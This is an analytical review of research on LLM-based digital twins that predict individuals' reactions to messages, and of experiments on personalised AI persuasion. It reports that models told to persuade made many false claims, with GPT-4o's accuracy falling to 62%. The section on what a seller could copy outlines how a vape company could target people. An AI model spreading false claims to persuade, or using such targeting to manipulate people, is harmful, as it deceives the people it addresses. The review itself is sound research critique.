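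The best three-category accuracies across all the twins were 75% for content, 66% for coping and 70% for quitting. High accuracy was easier to reach on content because most people rated it highly. GPT-4o mini, given only a profile, scored 69% on content with a kappa of 0.004, which means its predictions agreed with people's actual ratings barely more often than expected by chance.

The prompts may also have reduced the accuracy of the models without past ratings. They told the model not to default to the middle and to favor extreme ratings when a message strongly fitted or clashed with the person's history. The examples from other people were also deliberately extreme. Real ratings mostly fell between 3 and 5. GPT-5 with only a profile was right about quitting 20% of the time, the same as random guessing among five answers. Some of the twins' advantage may therefore come from seeing how smokers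 in general use the scale, which the prompts could have conveyed by giving the average rating.

### Personal taste or generous rating

As with the news posts, past ratings may improve accuracy only by revealing the person effect, here how generously a smoker rates, which doesn't help an app choose between messages. The published comparisons do not include a program that predicts each smoker's own average, so its likely score has to be estimated. The standard errors in Hamoud and colleagues' analysis imply that differences between people account for roughly 35% to 50% of the variance in ratings, much more than the 18.6% for arousal after news posts. If that share is b, the average of seven past ratings should correlate with a new rating at:

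correlation = b ÷ √(b + (1 − b) ÷ 7)

With b at 0.4, the correlation is 0.57. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding such predictions to whole numbers would give the exact answer about 42% of the time for content and 35% to 36% for coping and quitting. Without the classifier's hints, the five twins scored 42% to 48% for content and 33% to 45% for the other two. A program given only how generously each person rates would therefore have matched some of the twins. The best twins beat this rough estimate by several percentage points and may have captured something more. But ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which would probably raise the simple program's score.

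Other results also suggest that the twins learned little about taste. They were about as accurate with one past rating as with seven, even though one rating can hardly reveal which sorts of message suit a person. Telling the models whether a message was about distraction or acceptance helped only slightly. Hamoud and colleagues found few differences between groups of smokers in which type they preferred, but people with more motivation to quit gave higher ratings on every question.

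The twins' predictions were spread across all five ratings, while the other predictors' were limited to one or two. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to individual differences. However, a program that always predicted a person's average rating would also spread its predictions, because some people rate high and others low. A within-person correlation between predicted and actual ratings would separate the two explanations, though with three test messages per person it would have to be pooled over many smokers.

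### Choosing the best messages

The study's top-K test is closer to what an app does. The model picks the K messages with the highest predicted ratings, and its score is the average rating people actually gave those messages. The study compares this score with those of random choice and an "oracle" that picks by the true ratings. Messages chosen by the twins had higher average ratings than random ones on all three questions, most consistently with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Their averages were less than half a point below the oracle's on the five-point scale, and the gap shrank as K grew.

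A half-point gap between a model and the oracle can be a large part of the possible improvement over random choice. If a smoker's true ratings of three messages are 3, 4 and 5, a random choice averages 4 and the oracle gets 5, so a model whose choices average 4.5 has achieved half of that improvement. The gap also shrinks to zero as K approaches the total number of messages, because every method then selects the same ones.

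How much the test shows about personal fit depends on which messages are ranked together. If the model ranks messages separately for each smoker, it gains nothing from knowing who rates generously. If it ranks ratings by different smokers in a single list, it can succeed by choosing whatever the generous raters saw. If it ranks messages by their average appeal, it identifies messages that are popular with smokers in general. An app could use that last result, but would not need digital twins to do so. The informative comparison is with a program that sends everyone the messages with the highest average ratings, and comparisons with random choice or the oracle cannot replace it.

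### Whether highly rated messages help people quit

Researchers call such ratings perceived message effectiveness, and health campaigns have long used them to choose between drafts. *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use*, a recent study, used them to evaluate candidate messages and cited meta-analyses linking the ratings to quitting. Across six studies that followed people over time, those who rated anti-smoking messages higher were more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and to quit or try to quit (0.20).

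These correlations are based on comparisons between people, but designers of a campaign or an app have to compare messages. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as in this invented example.

| Smoker | Message | Rating | Later cut in cigarettes per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | A | 5 | 8 |
| Beth | A | 3 | 2 |
| Carl | B | 4 | 10 |
| Dina | B | 2 | 4 |

Across the four smokers, ratings and cuts in smoking correlate at 0.71. Message A has the higher average rating, 4 against 3, but message B has the larger average cut, 7 cigarettes against 5. The correlation could arise even if neither message had any effect. Smokers who are already about to quit may like any message that tells them to quit, and then quit as they had planned. Motivated smokers gave higher ratings in Hamoud and colleagues' data, which fits this explanation.

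Comparisons between messages have given much weaker support. In 151 comparisons of two messages, the one with higher perceived effectiveness was actually more persuasive only 58% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on perceived and actual effectiveness was −0.05. Noise may explain some of this failure, because an experiment can easily misorder two messages that work about equally well. Several communication researchers still defend the ratings, partly because the questions used to collect them vary so much. Asking whether a message discourages someone from smoking may work better than asking whether it is convincing or attention-grabbing.

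A three-week trial supports that distinction. It randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping advertisements or neutral videos about vaping. The advertisements got higher ratings for discouraging vaping (3.89 against 2.91 out of 5), and their viewers were less open to vaping at the end (2.18 against 2.36 on a 4-point scale). Ratings of discouragement also predicted later openness to vaping better than ratings of the advertisement's qualities did. However, an app has to choose between plausible messages. The trial included one such comparison, between advertisements about health harms and those about addiction. The health-harm advertisements got higher ratings (3.99 against 3.80), but the difference in openness to vaping afterwards (2.16 against 2.21) could easily be due to chance.

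For the smokers' app, this suggests that predicted ratings for coping and quitting are a better guide than those for content. It would probably be better still to predict how much a message changes a smoker's attitudes or intentions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* found across 317 studies that messages' relative effects on attitudes and intentions were very similar to their relative effects on behavior.

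### Trials that chose messages by predicted rating

*Impact of a Collective Intelligence Tailored Messaging System on Smoking Cessation* (Sadasivam, Borglund and colleagues, 2016) tested a program that predicts how smokers will rate messages, and measured whether the smokers quit. The program learned from 16,920 ratings by 846 current or former smokers. It represented each person and each message by a short list of numbers and multiplied the two lists to predict a rating, without using a language model. Unlike the word-counting classifier in the Serbian study, this kind of program can rank messages differently for different people. The program in this study also updated its predictions as new ratings arrived.

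They randomly assigned 120 smokers to receive daily messages from either this program or an older system that matched messages to a person's readiness to quit. Both drew from the same 261 messages, and the older system had already helped people quit in a trial with 900 smokers. Smokers rated whether each day's message influenced them to quit, and their average rating reached "agree" on 73% of days with the new program and 44% with the older system. Among those who completed the follow-up, 36% of the new program's group and 32% of the older system's group had stopped smoking for at least a day.

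The trial therefore shows that past ratings can be used to pick messages that people rate more highly, but it doesn't show that those messages help people quit. It was too small to settle that. With 55 and 34 people at follow-up, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 percentage points in favor of the older system to 24 in favor of the new one. Stopping for a single day is also weak evidence that someone has quit.

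*A Mobile Health Solution Complementing Psychopharmacology-Supported Smoking Cessation* describes another trial of a program that recommended messages. The share of messages that smokers marked as liked did not differ significantly between those who quit and those who didn't. But smokers rated only 2,617 of the 17,111 messages, and the calculation counted unrated messages as not liked, so the share partly measured how often smokers responded. Hamoud and colleagues have put some of their own messages into a trial that measures smoking urges and behavior in daily life. Comparing the twins' predictions with those results would show whether messages predicted to be helpful to a smoker actually weaken the urge.

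### What a seller could copy

A vape company could build the same system with only a short profile of each person and a few of their ratings of its advertisements. Ratings only weakly predict behavior, but the company could train on clicks and purchases instead. It can record these quickly, whereas a health service may wait months to learn whether someone has quit.

A twin that has learned only how generously a person rates messages could still be useful to a seller. If people who give high ratings are already inclined to do what a message asks, the seller can use the twin to choose whom to approach, though not which message to send. A clinic could use the same information to find smokers who respond to none of its messages and offer them a counselor or medication.

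## Models of individuals built from 500 survey answers

The digital twins in the smoking study used at most seven past ratings per person, all of similar messages. Other researchers have built twins from hundreds of answers about a person's life and tested them on unrelated topics. Few of these tests concern feelings, but one dataset includes repeated answers from the same people, so researchers can separate the stable part of a person's answers from noise.

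### From Facebook likes to two-hour interviews

In *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) used Facebook likes to predict users' Big Five scores. The predictions correlated with users' own scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for judgments by friends, relatives and others who knew them. This is a high correlation across people, but the task was easier than predicting a reaction to a message. The program was trained on many other users' questionnaires, and averaging many answers into a personality score removes much of the noise.

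In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, and the researchers put each transcript in a language model's prompt. The model then predicted each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. It reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as they did themselves two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites a later version of the study that reports 83% with interviews alone and 74% with demographics alone. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) object that the data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

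### Accuracy relative to people's own consistency

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public dataset for this purpose. 2,058 Americans each spent almost two and a half hours in early 2025 answering 500 questions about their demographics, personality, mental abilities and economic preferences. The personality questions included scales for anxiety, depression and empathy. Of the 500 questions, 88 came from a study of prices and 16 well-known experiments on biases in judgment. The researchers left these 88 out of the twins' profiles and asked the same people to answer them again a few weeks later.

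The researchers scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer:

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| ÷ range of the scale

A prediction of 6 for an answer of 5 on a 7-point scale scores 1 − 1 ÷ 6 = 0.83. Twins based on GPT-4.1 mini averaged 71.7%, and people's own repeated answers averaged 81.7%. Dividing the first average by the second gives the dataset's main reported figure, just under 88%.

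However, random answers scored 59.2%, which is already 72% of people's own consistency of 81.7%. The twins' score of 71.7% was only 56% of the way from the random score to people's own consistency.

### The same people answer new questions

Peng's team, based mainly at Columbia University, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. The team preregistered the studies by publishing the plans in advance. The team measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share a news article and attitudes toward hiring algorithms. Many of the materials were new, so the model could not have memorized those results.

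Each participant's twin answered the same questions. The researchers ran GPT-4.1 with the full profile, with 14 demographic facts and with no personal information.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average across-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

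On a 7-point scale, predictions using the full profile were closer to people's answers by 0.08 points than predictions using no personal information, and by 0.01 points than predictions using demographics. The second difference could easily be due to chance. The profile was more useful for ranking people, although a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variance in their answers. The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.

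GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models did no better than GPT-4.1, so the choice of model did not explain the weak results. GPT-4.1's correlation rose to 0.232 when the researchers turned off the randomness in its answers. They also trained a conventional program on the same profiles and up to 650 people's answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The profiles may therefore contain little information about many of these outcomes.

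### Why high accuracy and low correlation are compatible

A model can be fairly accurate by predicting the average answer to each question, because most people's answers are not far from the average. This does not raise its across-person correlation.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this explanation by predicting that each person would give the average of other people's answers. On the Twin-2K-500 questions, this average reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, compared with 89.0% for the twins in the same reconstruction. It also beat the language model in the new studies and in two other datasets. So a score of 87% to 88% is not evidence that a model can tell people apart.

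The comparison favors the average in one respect, because calculating the average requires other people's answers to the same question, while twins can make predictions before anyone has answered. Peng and colleagues estimated that the conventional program needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy.

*ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) recommends using cheap panels of twins to screen ideas and compare wordings before a study with people. These uses mostly need averages, but even the twins' averages were imprecise, typically missing the human average on a question by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues compare this error to that of surveying only ten people.

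A profile can also improve the correlation without improving accuracy. Suppose two people of the same age, income and politics answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while a model given their full profiles predicts 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full-profile predictions put the two people in the right order.

### Why correlations across questions are higher

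Park's group calculated correlations across questions for each person, and Peng's group calculated them across people for each question. Within-person correlations are usually higher because knowing the average answer to each question also raises them.

Suppose someone answers two questions with 3 and 5, and a model predicts 5 and 3. The within-person correlation is −1. Adding a question about losing a wallet, where the answer and prediction are both 1, and another about winning a prize, where both are 7, raises the correlation to 0.8, although the model has no new information about this person.

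In the new studies, Ahn and colleagues found an average within-person correlation of 0.35 for GPT-4.1 with full profiles, compared with 0.42 when using other people's average answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern when they ran newer models on Twin-2K-500. Most across-person correlations were below 0.30, while within-person correlations were medium to large.

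### How much of the person the twins miss

The low across-person correlations could also mean that people's answers are mostly noise. Ahn and colleagues checked this using 49 questions that people had answered twice, about four weeks apart. After removing each question's average, they divided the remaining variance into three parts:

- The person effect made up 6.4%.
- A stable response to the particular question, the counterpart of the person-by-message effect, made up 54.8%.
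- Noise made up 38.8%.

The twins recovered about a third of the person effect but only a tenth of the stable responses to particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those responses, so most of what the twins missed there was predictable in principle.

These percentages probably don't carry over to reactions to messages. The survey questions covered very different subjects, so a person's general habit of answering high or low can have little influence on the answers. That habit has more influence when people rate similar messages on one emotion scale, as the news and smoking data suggest.

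The twins' small success depended on information about the specific person. Their predictions explained 4.4% of people's departures from the average answers in the new studies, but at most 0.04% when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions to other participants.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' errors and found five.

| Distortion | Example |
|---|---|
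| Insufficient individuation: twins differ too little from one another | People and twins gave consumer fees almost the same average fairness rating (3.28 and 3.27 out of 7), but the twins' ratings had half the spread |
| Stereotyping: twins rely too heavily on demographics | Conservatives supported price regulation less than liberals did, and the link with ideology was more than twice as strong among the twins |
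| Representation bias: twins fit some groups better than others | Predictions were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics |
| Ideological bias: twins favor certain views | Twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than people were, and saw online ad targeting as less intrusive |
| Hyper-rationality: twins know and reason too much | People chose the correct definition of fees such as a hotel's "resort fee" 52% of the time, and twins did so 99.9% of the time |

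The researchers suggest judging progress on individuation by whether twins' answers vary as much as people's. That is a sensible goal for simulating a population but not for predicting individuals. Squared error is lowest when the spread of predictions equals the spread of people's answers multiplied by the correlation between predictions and answers. With a correlation of about 0.2, the ideal spread is about a fifth of the human one, but the twins' typical spread was 63% of it, about three times the ideal.

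Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1, which means training it further on human answers, raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread but reduced the variance explained by responses to particular questions from 4.3% to 1.7%. They also found little benefit from Kolluri and colleagues' training on social science experiments. On studies left out of that training, the resulting model explained 1.8% of people's departures from the average, the same as GPT-4o mini without fine-tuning.

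Part of the evidence for stereotyping is also weaker than it looks. Peng and colleagues note that full-profile twins' answers were closer to those of demographics-only twins than to those of the people they modeled. This could happen without stereotyping, because both sets of twins come from the same model and people's answers contain noise that no model can predict. The exaggerated link between ideology and support for regulation is more convincing evidence of stereotyping.

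The researchers suspect that representation bias comes from uneven training data. For political moderates, a simpler explanation may be that they give answers closer to the average, which would make any model that predicts averages more accurate for them.

Twins sometimes reproduced published findings instead of the behavior of the people they represented. Participants showed a default effect, a tendency to keep whichever option they already have, in a question about green energy but not in a well-known one about organ donation. The twins showed it only in the organ donation question, probably because GPT-4.1's training data included the original study.

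Some of these errors depend on the model. In Zhang and Ma's tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of the 16 effects that Toubia's group had tested in people, while the other models reproduced five to seven.

### Outcomes that measured feelings

Only a few of the 19 studies concerned feelings. The most relevant one had 1,000 participants and tested whether a short writing task changes how people feel. Some participants wrote about a time when they were grateful for someone's help, and others about their morning routine. They then rated how grateful they felt from 1 to 7. The average was 6.00 after writing about gratitude and 5.19 after writing about the routine, a difference of 0.81 points. The twins did the same task, and their difference was 1.33 points. Other participants wrote about an event that they could or could not control. Writing about a lack of control raised the feeling of lacking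 control by 0.32 points in people and by 1.00 in twins.

The twins therefore got the direction of both effects right but overestimated their size, as GPT-4 did when predicting the results of experiments. These averages don't show whether the twins can predict which people will feel most grateful.

In the same study, the across-person correlation for an outcome labeled "Lack of Control" rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full profile, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. But this outcome may have been a combined score for mental fatigue and desire for predictability rather than a momentary feeling. The accuracies imply average errors of about 0.6 points. Such errors are too small for people's direct ratings of control, which varied widely, and fit the combined score much better. Desire for predictability is a fairly stable trait, and the profiles already included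 a questionnaire about a closely related one, the need for definite answers. The high correlation may therefore come largely from matching one trait questionnaire to another.

Two other studies asked participants to forecast emotions. In one, participants read part of a book and predicted how pleasant and how arousing the next chapter would be. Their predictions correlated positively with their twins' predictions, but this may partly reflect differences in the text, since participants saw different versions of the question. In the other, participants forecast their feelings in absurd scenarios, and the instructions affected their forecasts more than the twins' forecasts.

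Among the 164 outcomes, correlations were lower for positive or negative evaluations and for questions where some answers are more socially acceptable than others. Reactions to messages often involve both evaluation and pressure to give an acceptable answer.

### What a profile needs to contain

Research from 2026 suggests that the relevance of a person's answers matters more than their number. Ahn and colleagues' analysis implies that the twins recovered about a quarter of the stable, question-specific differences between people on ten questions about support for particular policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions about other subjects. The profiles included party and political ideology, which are good predictors of support for a policy but poor predictors of how someone judges a probability.

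This imbalance may help explain an even lower result in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), whose main test also uses Twin-2K-500. Ahn and colleagues cite the paper's median across-person correlation as 0.028.

Giving a model only the relevant information about a person can work about as well as giving it everything. When Zhang and Ma had models predict people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, a small set of closely related facts did nearly as well as the full profile. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a program that learns which parts of a profile matter for the pricing questions in Twin-2K-500 and reduces them to a short description with rules for using it. No model given the full survey record did detectably better.

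Kinzinger and Hartmann got much higher correlations using an existing survey, the German Socio-Economic Panel. They gave three open-weight models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people and tested them on 183 other questions. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest across-person correlation, 0.59. Qwen 3's correlation was only 0.30 when it was given demographics alone.

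These results don't contradict the Columbia-led study, because the German study drew its test questions at random from the same survey as its profiles. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but related questions remained. Many questions concerned employment, housing or migration, where one fact often implies another, and fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. The German study shows that a company could use its existing records to fill in missing facts about a customer, but it offers much less evidence that the company could predict how that customer would feel about a new message.

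## Persuasion experiments that give the model information about the person

A company that builds a digital twin of a customer may care more about changing the customer's answers than about predicting them. Researchers can test this use directly by giving a model some facts about a person, having it write a message or hold a conversation, and measuring how much the person's opinion or behavior changes. The facts have mostly been demographics, political views or personality scores. Almost none of the experiments checked whether the model could predict how the person would feel.

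To measure what facts about the person contribute, researchers have to compare the same model with and without them. Suppose a generic message moves opinions by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a message tailored to the recipient moves them by 8.5, and a message tailored to somebody else moves them by 6. Tailoring then adds half a point, although comparing the two tailored messages would suggest 2.5. Comparing the model with a human persuader can also mislead, because the difference includes any general advantage the model has as a writer.

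### Conflicting results in 2024

In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported that people preferred advertisements and political appeals that OpenAI's models had tailored to their personality or moral values. In most tests, they compared a tailored message with one meant for a different kind of person. When they compared tailored advertisements with generic ones, people who saw a tailored one were willing to pay $117 more for a weekend in Rome, but not clearly more for a pair of sneakers.

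In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages a model wrote for particular recipients were no more persuasive than its generic ones, according to the summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Both results could be correct, since liking an advertisement is different from changing one's mind about a policy.

### GPT-4 with and without personal facts

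In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people had short debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation, according to Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are*. People who debated GPT-4 when it was given this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated another person.

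News reports often quoted a different figure from the same result, 64.4%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of:

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

GPT-4 with personal facts was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Equally persuasive opponents would each win 50%. Gizmodo misread the figure when it called the model "64.4% more persuasive".

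Both figures compare a model that had personal facts to a human opponent, so they don't isolate the effect of the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts does, and the original article reported that difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (P = 0.07). The estimate is 48.7% higher odds with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the facts may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

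Dividing 1.812 by 1.487 gives 1.22, so GPT-4 without facts about the person had about 22% higher odds than a human opponent. That difference could also be due to chance. An early version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports a p-value of 0.31 for it. The 81% increase in odds therefore combines a possible advantage from using the model with a possible advantage from giving it those facts, and the experiment was too small to establish either one separately.

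*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes a similar problem in work by Lin and colleagues. In three experiments on political persuasion, chatbots tailored their answers to participants' political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, some participants received answers without personalization, and the personalized and non-personalized answers did not differ significantly in persuasiveness.

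*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies available by May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. Pooling doesn't help much in judging the effect of personalization, because only one of the 12 effect estimates involved it, and that one came from the debates with GPT-4.

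Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used a larger sample and the right comparison. In May 2024 they asked 3,681 Americans for their views on either immigration or the place of politics in school classrooms, then had GPT-4 argue for the other side. Some participants read a generic message, while others read one tailored to them. For the tailored messages, GPT-4's prompt included the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, marital status, income, occupation, education, home city and politics, and told it not to mention these facts openly. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with the model.

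Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points with or without tailoring. The main exception was on immigration, where a gentle interviewing style that asked people to reflect on their own views had no clear effect. The model had the personal facts in both kinds of conversation, so the effect of tailoring can be measured only by comparing the two single messages.

The experiment could reliably detect differences of about two points. Argyle and colleagues argue that theories of tailored persuasion predict gains at least that large, and the results are evidence against those theories. However, the experiment could have missed a one-point gain, which would still be a quarter to two fifths of the whole effect. Detecting a gain that small would take a much larger experiment.

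### A small gain among 77,000 people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments, which *Science* published later that year. They had 19 models argue for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They tried three ways of using personal information:

- They put the person's starting opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the person's written explanation of that opinion into the prompt.
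- They trained models further on conversations that came with this information and nine other facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict from the same information which reply would be most persuasive. The chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the best prediction.

On average, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the effect of a conversation (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so the gain was about a twentieth of the total, and other changes had larger effects.

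| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using a model with ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-weight Llama models) | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

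Of these experiments, the one with the personalized reward model comes closest to testing individual prediction as a persuader would use it. The model predicts how a particular person will respond to several possible replies, and the system uses the predictions to choose one. But the model predicts changes of opinion, not feelings, and its benefit was small. That could be because its predictions were poor or because the same replies worked best for nearly everyone.

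The 0.43 points may understate the value of adapting to a person. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so even a model without a profile could respond to concerns the person raised. The experiments measured the value of having some of that information in advance. This can't explain Argyle's results, though, because a model that writes a single message has no replies to adapt to.

### More information, faster

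In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Several, such as storytelling, were closer to emotional or personal persuasion than to argument. Two of these, appealing to the listener's moral values and inviting the listener to share experiences without judgment, were less persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when using it, compared with fewer than 10 when using the other strategies. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

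When models made more claims, they also made more false ones. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 78% of the time with other strategies and 62% of the time with the facts strategy. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, because instructing a model to invent information made it no more persuasive.

Models using the same approach were more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to rely on facts and evidence, and compared them with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced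 against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

The researchers also tested a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and take about as long to send them.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per message | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
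| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

The restricted AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The restriction reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and participants rated the arguments as much weaker and reported learning much less. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion.

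This is good evidence that information is the main source of the AI's advantage, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The restriction changed both the length and speed of messages. People also felt less understood by the restricted AI, though that rating fell only about half as much as the two ratings for information. The link with the number of claims is a correlation between group averages, but the human persuaders' accounts of their methods give it some support. In 71% of human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

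Claude Opus 4.6 also increased real donations more than professional fundraisers did. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude or a fundraiser. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking with Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking with a fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

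Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

These results mean that a manipulator could use a persuasive system that knows little about its target. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* also summarizes research suggesting that emotionally framed messages from language models are less persuasive than reasoned ones. That finding is about emotional wording, though, and a model that predicted a person's feelings well might still use the prediction to decide which facts to mention, or to avoid an emotional appeal that would put the person off.

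### Messages for the wrong person

Giving money is often more emotional than judging a policy, so donation appeals might benefit more from tailoring. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, had GPT-4.5 and human writers produce short social media posts for cancer charities. They divided American participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six posts and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it.

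Some posts targeted the participant's own group, some were generic, and some targeted a group opposite in every respect. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man saw a post meant for a young, nonreligious, left-wing woman. In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts for the opposite group raised the least money, and tailored posts did no better than generic ones. The second experiment, with 642 people, gave these results.

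| Measure | Tailored to the reader | Generic | Tailored to the opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given per post, all writers | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of people's posts (1 to 7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

This time, tailored posts raised more money than generic ones, by about a quarter of a cent per post. The human writers wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize for effective posts, while GPT-4.5's posts were the same as before. The gain did not differ significantly between human and AI writers, so it isn't clear how much the model's tailoring contributed. Since each person had ten cents to divide, the gain may also reflect money moving from one charity to another.

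GPT-4.5's tailored posts were rated 0.38 points higher than posts for the opposite group, but no higher than generic posts. A charity therefore has little to gain from relying on a model's guesses about its readers, and risks a loss when a guess is wrong. Few real mistakes would be as complete as the ones in this experiment, though, and a post that gets one trait wrong may do less harm.

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailoring with paid advertisements on Meta's platforms. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote versions for four demographic groups by changing the tone, adding themes that might interest the group or emphasizing different parts of the source material. No tailoring strategy significantly increased engagement, and some reduced it for some groups. Survey ratings of the advertisements also differed from users' actual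 responses, much as ratings of anti-smoking messages are an unreliable guide to which message works better.

These advertisements went to groups, so they don't test prediction about individuals. Meta's software also decides who sees each advertisement, and tailored wording alone shifted delivery toward the intended group by up to 8%. Different versions may therefore have reached somewhat different people, which makes it harder to tell how much of any difference in engagement came from the wording.

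### Which personal facts matter

Teeny and Matz argue that many experiments tailored messages to the wrong facts about people. In Yazan and colleagues' summary, tailoring to demographics or opinions should not help unless people consider those characteristics important. For example, stressing a woman's age group should not make a message more persuasive to her if she never thinks of herself in terms of her age. Teeny and Matz recommend tailoring to deeper characteristics, such as personality traits and moral values.

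Some evidence supports them. Matz and colleagues got their gains by tailoring messages to these characteristics. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which product advertisements tailored to openness, one of the Big Five traits, improved attitudes and intentions to buy. Tailoring to neuroticism did not have this benefit. In another experiment in the survey, political advertisements that matched people's personalities got slightly higher persuasiveness ratings than other versions. Most of this support comes from ratings and stated intentions, and some of it depends on comparisons with mismatched messages.

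Other results are harder to reconcile with the argument. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own written reasons for their opinions. These reasons contain far more information than a demographic label about what someone wants and believes, which is the kind of information that should be useful according to appraisal theory. Yet including them increased persuasion by less than one point. Models told to appeal to moral values were also less persuasive than models simply told to persuade, although they had to guess each person's values because none had been measured.

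None of these experiments randomly gave a model demographics for some people and personality scores or moral values for others, while keeping the topic and the measure of persuasion the same, so the argument remains plausible but poorly tested. Argyle and colleagues also acknowledge that facts that are harder to obtain might work better than the ones they used.

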